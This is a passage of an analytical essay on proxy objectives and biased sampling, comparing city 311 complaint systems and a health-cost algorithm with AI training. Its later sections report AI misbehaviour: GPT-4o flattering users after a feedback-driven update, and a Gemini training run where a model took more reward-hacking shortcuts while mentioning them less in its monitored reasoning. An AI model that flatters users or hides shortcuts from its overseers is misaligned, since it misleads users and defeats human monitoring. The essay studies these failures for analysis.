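| Roots, sewers and sidewalks | 15% | 99% | 64% | 11% |

The balanced policy would inspect nearly every root problem, such as a broken sidewalk, in Manhattan but only about one in nine in Queens. Applying the study's cost formula to its figures shows that the gap between the best- and worst-served boroughs for these requests more than doubles, from about 155 to 361. The total across all six types still falls because the gaps for the other five shrink from about 1,000 to under 150. Liu and Garg acknowledge that a city may dislike the high rates of dropped requests, and suggest that it could then change the objective or add limits.

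The efficiency gain also depends on the weights. In consultation with the department, the researchers gave hazards a weight of 10 and pruning a weight of 4. Inspectors' risk ratings differ much less between the two categories, averaging around 7 for hazards and between 5 and 7 for pruning. With those ratings as weights, the balanced policy's efficiency gain over the actual inspections shrinks from 19 percent to 3 percent, but its equity gain remains large.

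Both objectives still count only requests. If residents of a borough stop reporting half of their problems, the efficiency loss includes only the half they still report, and the equity loss also omits the unreported half because it compares costs per request. Liu and Garg note that a city could add estimated reporting delays to the model, which would account for late reports but not for problems that nobody ever reports.

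When Liu and Garg described the collaboration, the department was still revising its service level agreements and had not incorporated their results. Staff did find it useful to see what different objectives would mean for each borough.

### Why rebalancing the data failed in Bristol

A city could try to reduce bias in a prediction model with standard software. Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, using public data from Bristol City Council in England. They trained four kinds of model on data from 2016 to 2021 to predict crime rates in the city's wards, then tested the predictions on data from 2022. The models were accurate overall but made larger errors in wards with more ethnic minority residents.

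Bo and colleagues tried four methods of reducing the difference in errors between wards where a group's share of the population was high and wards where it was low. Oversampling duplicates records from the smaller set of wards, MixUp blends real records into artificial ones, perturbation adds random noise to resampled records, and reweighting makes some records count more during training. They called a method effective if it cut the difference by more than 25 percent.

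Researchers made 64 attempts, combining four models, four methods and four population groups. Three were effective. In one attempt, perturbation increased the difference in errors for wards with many Chinese residents from 13 to 24 crimes per 1,000 people.

The researchers attribute the failure partly to changes in the data over time. Crime fell during the COVID-19 lockdowns, the government changed who qualified for free school meals, and the census updates its figures on race and religion only once a decade, so a method that balances old records may not balance new ones. To test this explanation, they also mixed all the years together and set aside a random fifth, so that the training and test data were alike. Only six of 64 attempts were then effective, so change over time explains only a small part of the failure. A few of those six may also have been luck, because the results varied so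 much.

Another explanation is that other inputs, such as data on pupils and jobs, carry much of the same information as race and religion. When the researchers removed race and religion from one model, the difference for wards with many Chinese residents did not change. Some smaller differences shrank, including the one for white residents, which fell from 2.5 to 0.6.

A model will usually make larger errors in wards where crime is high or erratic, so unequal errors don't prove unfair treatment. The study also covers only one city and models that nobody used for real decisions. But it illustrates a general problem with these methods, which rearrange a city's existing records without adding information about what those records omit. Even if all 64 attempts had worked, the models would have predicted recorded crime equally well in every ward, including those where people rarely call the police.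 Kansas City's reweighted complaints favored neighborhoods with bad streets only because inspectors had scored the pavement.

### The case for keeping complaints

Scheduled inspections are a poor substitute for residents' reports when a problem is urgent. If limbs break at random times and an inspector passes each tree at regular intervals, a break goes undiscovered for half the interval on average. To match the estimated 4.3 days that residents of Queens take to report a serious hazard, inspectors would have to pass every tree every 8.6 days. With 700,000 street trees, that is about 81,000 trees a day. The department did about 48,000 inspections in all of 2019.

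The comparison is closer for problems that people rarely notice. A yearly inspection would find a root problem after six months on average, sooner than the estimated 221 days in Queens but later than the 111 days in Manhattan. It would also take more than 14 times as many inspections as the department did in 2019. A city should therefore rely on residents to report hazards they can see, and use its limited inspections to look for problems they tend to miss.

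Complaints also express what people want. A limb can be dangerous even if nobody minds it, but a request for a new tree is a preference about one's own street. In Streetsblog NYC's *Arboricide! City Quietly Axes Street Tree Requests* (2025), Brad Vogel, who has filed hundreds of planting requests in Brooklyn, said the old system "really democratizes the ability to grow the city’s tree canopy". On Earth Day in 2025, the department closed nearly two dozen of his requests, some from 2019. Residents who ask for a tree may also be more willing to water it, which would help because many young trees die early, but nobody seems to have tested this.

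An expert ranking reflects the priorities of the people who design it. The Heat Vulnerability Index combines heat and a lack of greenery with factors such as poverty and age, so a city that uses it will direct trees to where they might prevent deaths from heat. The index doesn't account for residents of a cooler neighborhood who want trees to absorb stormwater. An earlier version of NYC Parks' *Managing Tree Risk* warned that under the new assessment some small, low-risk dead trees would stay in place longer. That may be sensible, but the people who walk past those trees every day had no part in the decision. Such judgments also matter in the inspection model, where weights drawn from the department's staff and weights drawn from its inspectors' ratings implied quite different gains.

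A request queue also has weights, though nobody chose them. Jennifer Greenfeld, a senior parks official, told the city council that the old planting system was "really just serving communities who know how to request trees". It worked badly even for them, since only a few of Vogel's requests ever produced a tree. Residents who could afford it could move ahead in the line by donating $1,800 to a foundation linked to the department. People can at least challenge a published index. Council members attacked the nine-year cycle at a public hearing, and Lincoln Restler, who represents part of Brooklyn, asked how he could tell constituents to wait that long.

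Residents could also influence the weights instead of the order of individual jobs. A survey of a random sample would count someone who never calls 311 as much as someone who has filed hundreds of requests. New York has no regular survey of what residents think about its trees, and the NYC Comptroller suggested that one could help match spending to residents' needs. The department would still need reports to learn about specific problems, such as a limb that fell on Tuesday.

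### Combining reports with inspections

New York uses reports to learn about dangerous trees and a risk assessment to decide which to fix first. But urgent requests can use up the time for routine inspections. According to New Yorkers for Parks' *Testimony to NYC Council on Trees*, the city had more than 30,000 unresolved requests for tree care, and one winter storm added nearly 2,000. In Liu and Garg's model, inspectors do work without a promised response time only when no other requests are waiting. Routine inspections would fall into that category unless the city guaranteed them a share of its inspectors, as it does for hazards.

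The city could use part of that share to inspect places chosen at random and check what the reports omit. In the example of East and West, inspecting 100 of the 1,000 blocks in each district would mean giving up eight repairs in total. Inspectors would find about ten potholes in each district. If West's low number of reports meant that it had only a third as many potholes as East, they would find about three there, and the chance of finding ten or more would be less than 1 percent. The city could repair whatever they found, which would make up for some of those lost repairs.

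Random checks work less well for rare dangers. If one tree in 2,000 has a limb about to fall, inspectors would have to examine 20,000 trees to find ten, which is more than two-fifths of all the inspections New York did in 2019. The city could instead sample large, old trees more heavily and then correct for the difference when it compares neighborhoods. It would know exactly how much more often it had inspected those trees, whereas it can only estimate how much more often one neighborhood reports than another.

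## Are these cases evidence about specification failures in other AI systems?

A city that sends crews where people complain and a company that trains a chatbot on its users' ratings both act on signals that some people send and others don't. The similarity could be superficial, so whether the city cases are evidence about other AI systems depends on what exactly went wrong in the cities.

Goodhart's law is the usual explanation for such failures. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone puts pressure on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people often treat as one, and the municipal cases include examples of each.

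### Four ways a target can stop tracking its goal

In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. Suppose the goal is a block's need for repair, the measure is its number of reports on the same scale, and need and noise vary by equal amounts. Blocks whose reports are 4 points above average will, on average, have a need only 2 points above average, because the other 2 points are noise. Choosing the blocks with the most reports still finds more need than choosing at random, but less than the reports suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart problem to beat, because a city that knows how noisy its counts are can adjust the high ones downward.

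Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a range where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its designers planned for. For most households near an airport, more complaints probably mean more noise. But one household near Reagan National filed thousands of complaints, which reflect its readiness to complain more than the noise from planes, and an airport that ranked homes by complaints would put that household first.

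In causal Goodhart, the organization's own actions change the relationship between the measure and the goal. Someone who builds many windmills where a model predicts strong wind will slow the wind. Likewise, quick repairs reduce duplicate reports even if potholes are as common as before. An organization can also change the measure directly, as Chicago's buildings department did when it closed overdue complaints without acting on them. This changes the measure even if staff only meant to clear out old records.

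Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with their own aims. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. Since Chicago stopped taking tree trimming requests, some residents may have been reporting routine problems as emergencies, which would be a mild example of adversarial Goodhart.

### Most of the reporting gap existed before anyone used the reports

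The most important municipal failure fits none of Manheim and Garrabrant's four categories. They define a Goodhart effect as one where optimization causes the relationship between a proxy and its goal to collapse. But residents of Kansas City's poorer neighborhoods would under-report bad streets even if no department ever looked at the reports, so the fault is biased sampling. Portland's fines have the same fault because they followed complaints that were already uneven.

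One could object that the paper does cover this situation. It describes a measure with an additional cause that the organization has ignored:

M ~ normal(X + G, σ²)

Choosing places with many complaints also selects for places where residents are readier to report problems. Manheim and Garrabrant classify this as a worse form of regressional or extremal Goodhart, depending on how that readiness is distributed.

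Both descriptions apply to the East and West example. Most of the error comes from the milder rule, which divides the 40 repairs in proportion to reports and gives East 10 more than an even split would. Ranking potholes by their number of reports adds only about three more.

A city can often reduce a Goodhart effect by giving the measure less weight, but this won't correct biased sampling. Correcting it requires information about people who don't report.

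### A health program used cost in place of need

The closest measured parallel is in American health care. Many health systems use software to find candidates for programs that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

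The software used past insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Cost is related to need in much the same way as reports are related to potholes:

cost = need × spending per unit of need

Sick people cost more only if they get treatment. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The study suggests possible reasons, including difficulty with transport and child care, mistrust of doctors, and discrimination by them. Because of this cost gap, Black patients at the 97th percentile of the risk score had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score.

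Checking the predictions against later costs would not have exposed this. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, so the software looked fair. It looked even fairer in the overall averages, where Black patients had higher costs than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540) and slightly higher scores, even though they were also considerably sicker.

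The researchers then trained new models on the same patients, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the cost model.

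The study's more often quoted figures, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, come from a simulation with the original software. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. The swaps used illnesses recorded during the year being predicted, data that would not be available in advance. The change from 14.1 to 26.7 percent is therefore the better estimate of the effect a new label can have.

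The count of chronic conditions may still understate Black patients' needs, because a condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it, and Black patients had fewer outpatient visits. But blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so the main finding does not depend on diagnoses alone.

Doctors had a say in who joined the program, so they could have corrected the scores, but they changed little. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2 percent.

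The manufacturer confirmed the bias using data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers to combine predictions of cost and health in a new label, which reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure.

These cases are strong evidence that the municipal problem also occurs elsewhere. New York's graph neural network showed the same pattern when researchers trained it on reports instead of inspectors' ratings. In both cases, the choice of label mattered more than the quality of the software, and the problem did not depend on anyone cheating.

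### How chat models learn from ratings

A chat model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. Next, in reinforcement learning, it answers many requests, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these steps for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's reward signals include whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them.

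People can't score every answer during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human judgments. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that

Pr(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is again the logistic function. If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that 73 percent of raters will prefer A. The chat model then learns to write answers with a high r.

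The reward model is a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compares proxy reward models with a separate "gold" score that stands in for true quality. It gives the example of a reward model that learns to favor long answers because informative answers tend to be longer. The chat model can then raise its score by writing more without becoming more informative.

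The comparison also depends on who gives the ratings. Raters who are paid to judge answers a company has selected resemble city inspectors on assigned routes. Users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button are more like people who call 311, because they decide whether to respond.

### GPT-4o and the users who pressed a button

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

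One of the changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and that the model's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases. The company had written days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

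This could be read as another case of biased sampling, since most people who use a chatbot presumably never press either button. The hypothetical example below shows how such sampling could mislead a developer. Each answer goes to 1,000 users, and satisfied users are twice as likely to press a button after flattery as after an honest answer.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 700 | 600 |
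| Thumbs up | 35 (5% of them) | 60 (10% of them) |
| Dissatisfied users | 300 | 400 |
| Thumbs down | 30 (10% of them) | 40 (10% of them) |
| Positive share of ratings | 54% | 60% |

More people are satisfied with the honest answer, but the flattering one gets better ratings. A survey of randomly chosen users would correct the error.

OpenAI does not claim that selective feedback caused GPT-4o's flattery. It does not compare users who gave ratings with those who didn't, and its explanation concerns what feedback rewards, not who gives it. If most users enjoy flattery at the time and regret it later, ratings from every user would still favor the wrong answer. GPT-4o is therefore good evidence that a proxy objective can distort a chat model, but only suggestive evidence about selective feedback.

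The decision to release the update more closely resembles the municipal cases. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. The testers were like an inspector who reports a bad street in a district with few complaints.

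OpenAI promised to give such judgments more weight and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when the metrics look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which users could give feedback before some launches. That would reveal problems sooner, but the testers would again be volunteers, so their views could differ from those of other users.

### A penalty made a model mention its shortcuts less often

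Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to catch shortcuts, such as tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google does not penalize what its models write in this reasoning. Their example is a training run in which the company penalized shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the reasoning as well.

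Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

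The three figures measure different things, so the table puts them on one scale to make them easier to compare. It assumes that the number of shortcuts grew by 26 percent, as the signs of them did.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this assumption, the number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about 10 percent, while its use of the terminology fell by 61 percent. The model may have used fewer such words each time it mentioned one. The number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

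Shortcuts correspond to incidents in a 311 system, and mentions of them correspond to reports. The reporting propensity fell from 0.89 to 0.64. A developer who counted only mentions would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had risen by about a quarter. Google detected the increase because it also examined the solutions.

There is some evidence that the penalty stopped the mentions of shortcuts, since they stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible to the training process. The passage does not show that the penalty also caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened without it.

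The Gemini result is a clear case of causal Goodhart, because training acted directly on the signal that developers use for monitoring. To reproduce it, a city would have to do something like charge residents for each pothole they report, then treat the drop in reports as a sign of better roads.

### The argument that the municipal cases transfer

The argument's first premise is hard to dispute. It is often not practical for designers to observe their goal directly, so they use a signal that people produce. Cities use complaints, the health program used spending, and OpenAI used ratings, among other signals.

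The signal also has to depend on something besides the goal. Complaints depend on people's willingness to call, and spending depends on access to treatment. OpenAI acknowledges that ratings depend partly on how agreeable an answer is.

The argument also assumes that this other influence varies systematically. If willingness to report differed only at random between blocks, the differences would largely average out over a district. The Kansas City and health studies both found systematic differences, although the tree and pothole studies show that income can have opposite associations in different cities. The assumption is plausible for chatbot ratings but has not been shown, because the GPT-4o account has no data on who responds.

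Finally, nobody corrects the signal with an independent measurement before acting on it. Collecting more data of the same kind would not solve this problem. In *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), Kusner and Loftus explain that many different causal accounts can produce the same dataset, so a developer also needs experiments or expert knowledge to choose between them. The benchmark problem in 311 data is an example of this.

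If all four premises are true, a system that does exactly what its objective rewards will miss its goal, and predicting the signal more accurately won't help. That conclusion follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on evidence from any city. The municipal cases are useful because they show that all four premises can hold in real organizations for years. Chicago, for example, kept trimming trees by request for 14 years after consultants forecast large gains from ending the practice.

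Several researchers endorse some form of this reasoning. Manheim and Garrabrant write that these failures occur in algorithmic systems and in many human systems that rely on metrics. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) uses real-world case studies to describe how Goodhart's law works and propose ways to limit the harm when AI overemphasizes metrics. Obermeyer and colleagues expect the mechanisms they found in health care to operate in other sectors too.

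### Cities optimize weakly

Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart effects matter more as more power goes into optimizing the proxy, which is another reason to doubt that these cases are evidence about other AI systems. A city that sorts a few thousand requests optimizes its measure weakly compared with a training run that scores millions of answers.

A made-up example shows why the amount of pressure matters. Suppose a system writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Answer quality is normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from the average. The score equals quality, except that one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 10 points.

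| | Best of 10 answers | Best of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one contains the trick | 1% | More than 99.9% |
| Typical quality of the chosen answer, if the trick is harmless | 1.5 above average | 1.5 above average |
| Typical quality, if the trick also lowers quality by 3 | 1.5 above average | 1.5 below average |

Among 10,000 answers, about ten contain the trick, and the system chooses the best of those ten. The result is no better than if it had chosen from only 10 answers, even though it searched a thousand times as many. Without the trick, the best of the 10,000 would have been about 3.9 above average. Someone who had only seen the system choose from 10 answers would have had little reason to expect this problem.

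In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization of a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how common very large discrepancies are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) notes that whether the law holds at all depends on how thick this tail is relative to the goal's. Cities rarely optimize a measure far enough to show which case applies.

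The best reply is that biased sampling can cause failures without strong optimization. The health software only ranked patients by predicted cost, yet it still left out many of the sickest. The municipal cases therefore remain evidence about biased signals, but they provide very little evidence about failures that appear only under strong optimization.

### Queues do not search for loopholes

A queue applies the same rule to every request and doesn't search for ways to make a pothole look repaired. Reinforcement learning does search, by trying many answers and reinforcing those that score well. The shortcuts in the Gemini run came from that kind of search, and no pothole queue has produced anything comparable.

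However, the people who use or run a complaint queue can also look for loopholes. Residents near airports bought a button that files complaints, and a department can improve its punctuality figures by closing requests early. These people usually find loopholes slowly and where officials can see them, so officials have time to respond. Airport staff, for example, discounted the complaint totals.

Experience with weaker systems may also give little warning of how stronger ones will fail. *Embedded Agency* argues that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behavior can change sharply as a system grows more powerful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* advises caution about extrapolating from its own results, since the models of 2022 were not powerful enough to manipulate their reward deliberately. Tree inspections are an even poorer guide to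 stronger models than those experiments are.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) asks which models would be informative about the most extreme form of Goodhart's law, and finds that the earlier work it reviews, including Manheim and Garrabrant's, does not address the question directly. It discusses work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalizing the idea that leaving some human preferences out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic once the AI uses resources optimally. Chicago's health department also neglected routine inspections, which its complaint deadline did not cover. But the department was short of staff and far from optimal, and the city council could question its managers, so its failure is a poor model for a system that people could not easily correct.

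### Someone can go and look at a road

A city can send an inspector to score the pavement on a street, but AI developers often lack such a simple check. It is harder to test whether a chatbot gave good advice about a divorce, for example, because even experts may disagree and the consequences may take years to appear.

This difference makes the diagnosis more worrying for AI, since an error that nobody can measure is likely to last longer. The difference is a stronger objection to applying the same remedies to AI. Random inspections work in East and West because an inspector can check whether a pothole is there. If a developer asked randomly chosen users to rate their conversations, it would learn what typical users like. This would solve the problem of who responds, but users can still like bad advice.

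Some AI tasks are easier to inspect. A developer can test whether a program works, and Google found signs of shortcuts by examining solutions. The municipal remedies should transfer best to such tasks, because a developer can carefully check a small random sample and compare the results with the signal that is easier to collect.

Roads are also unusually easy to check among city problems. Heating failures in apartments, for instance, are much harder. But the health study had a better measure of need than most municipal studies. The distinction is therefore whether anyone can independently check that a goal was met, and both city government and AI have goals of each kind.

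### The cases were chosen because they failed

Auditors, journalists and researchers tend to write about systems that went wrong. Chicago's inspector general collected audits that had found a problem, and OpenAI published its long account of GPT-4o because an update had failed. A department whose complaints closely match its problems would attract little attention. The cases therefore can't show how often a proxy objective leads to a specification failure, in cities or in AI.

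These cases can still show that specification failures are possible and how they happen, since one well-measured case is enough for that. Some of the municipal evidence also went against expectations. The richest quarter of Kansas City got the fewest pothole repairs per mile, and thousands of aircraft noise complaints appear to have changed almost nothing. Researchers interested only in failures would have had less reason to report these results.

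This objection applies less to the health study than to most of the other cases. Its researchers describe the software as typical of its industry, and an evaluation by the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. Similar tools therefore probably shared the flaw, although the study measured it in only one.

To estimate how common the problem is, researchers would have to choose systems without knowing whether they had failed. They could pick 20 of the 86 tools in New York's public inventory at random and check what each one predicts, whether that depends on people's willingness or ability to come forward, and whether anyone has compared the results with an independent measure of need. For chat models, a developer could ask a random sample of users to rate their conversations and compare those ratings with the ones users volunteer. If the two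 sets of ratings agreed, the parallel with 311 would be much weaker for chat models than for health care.
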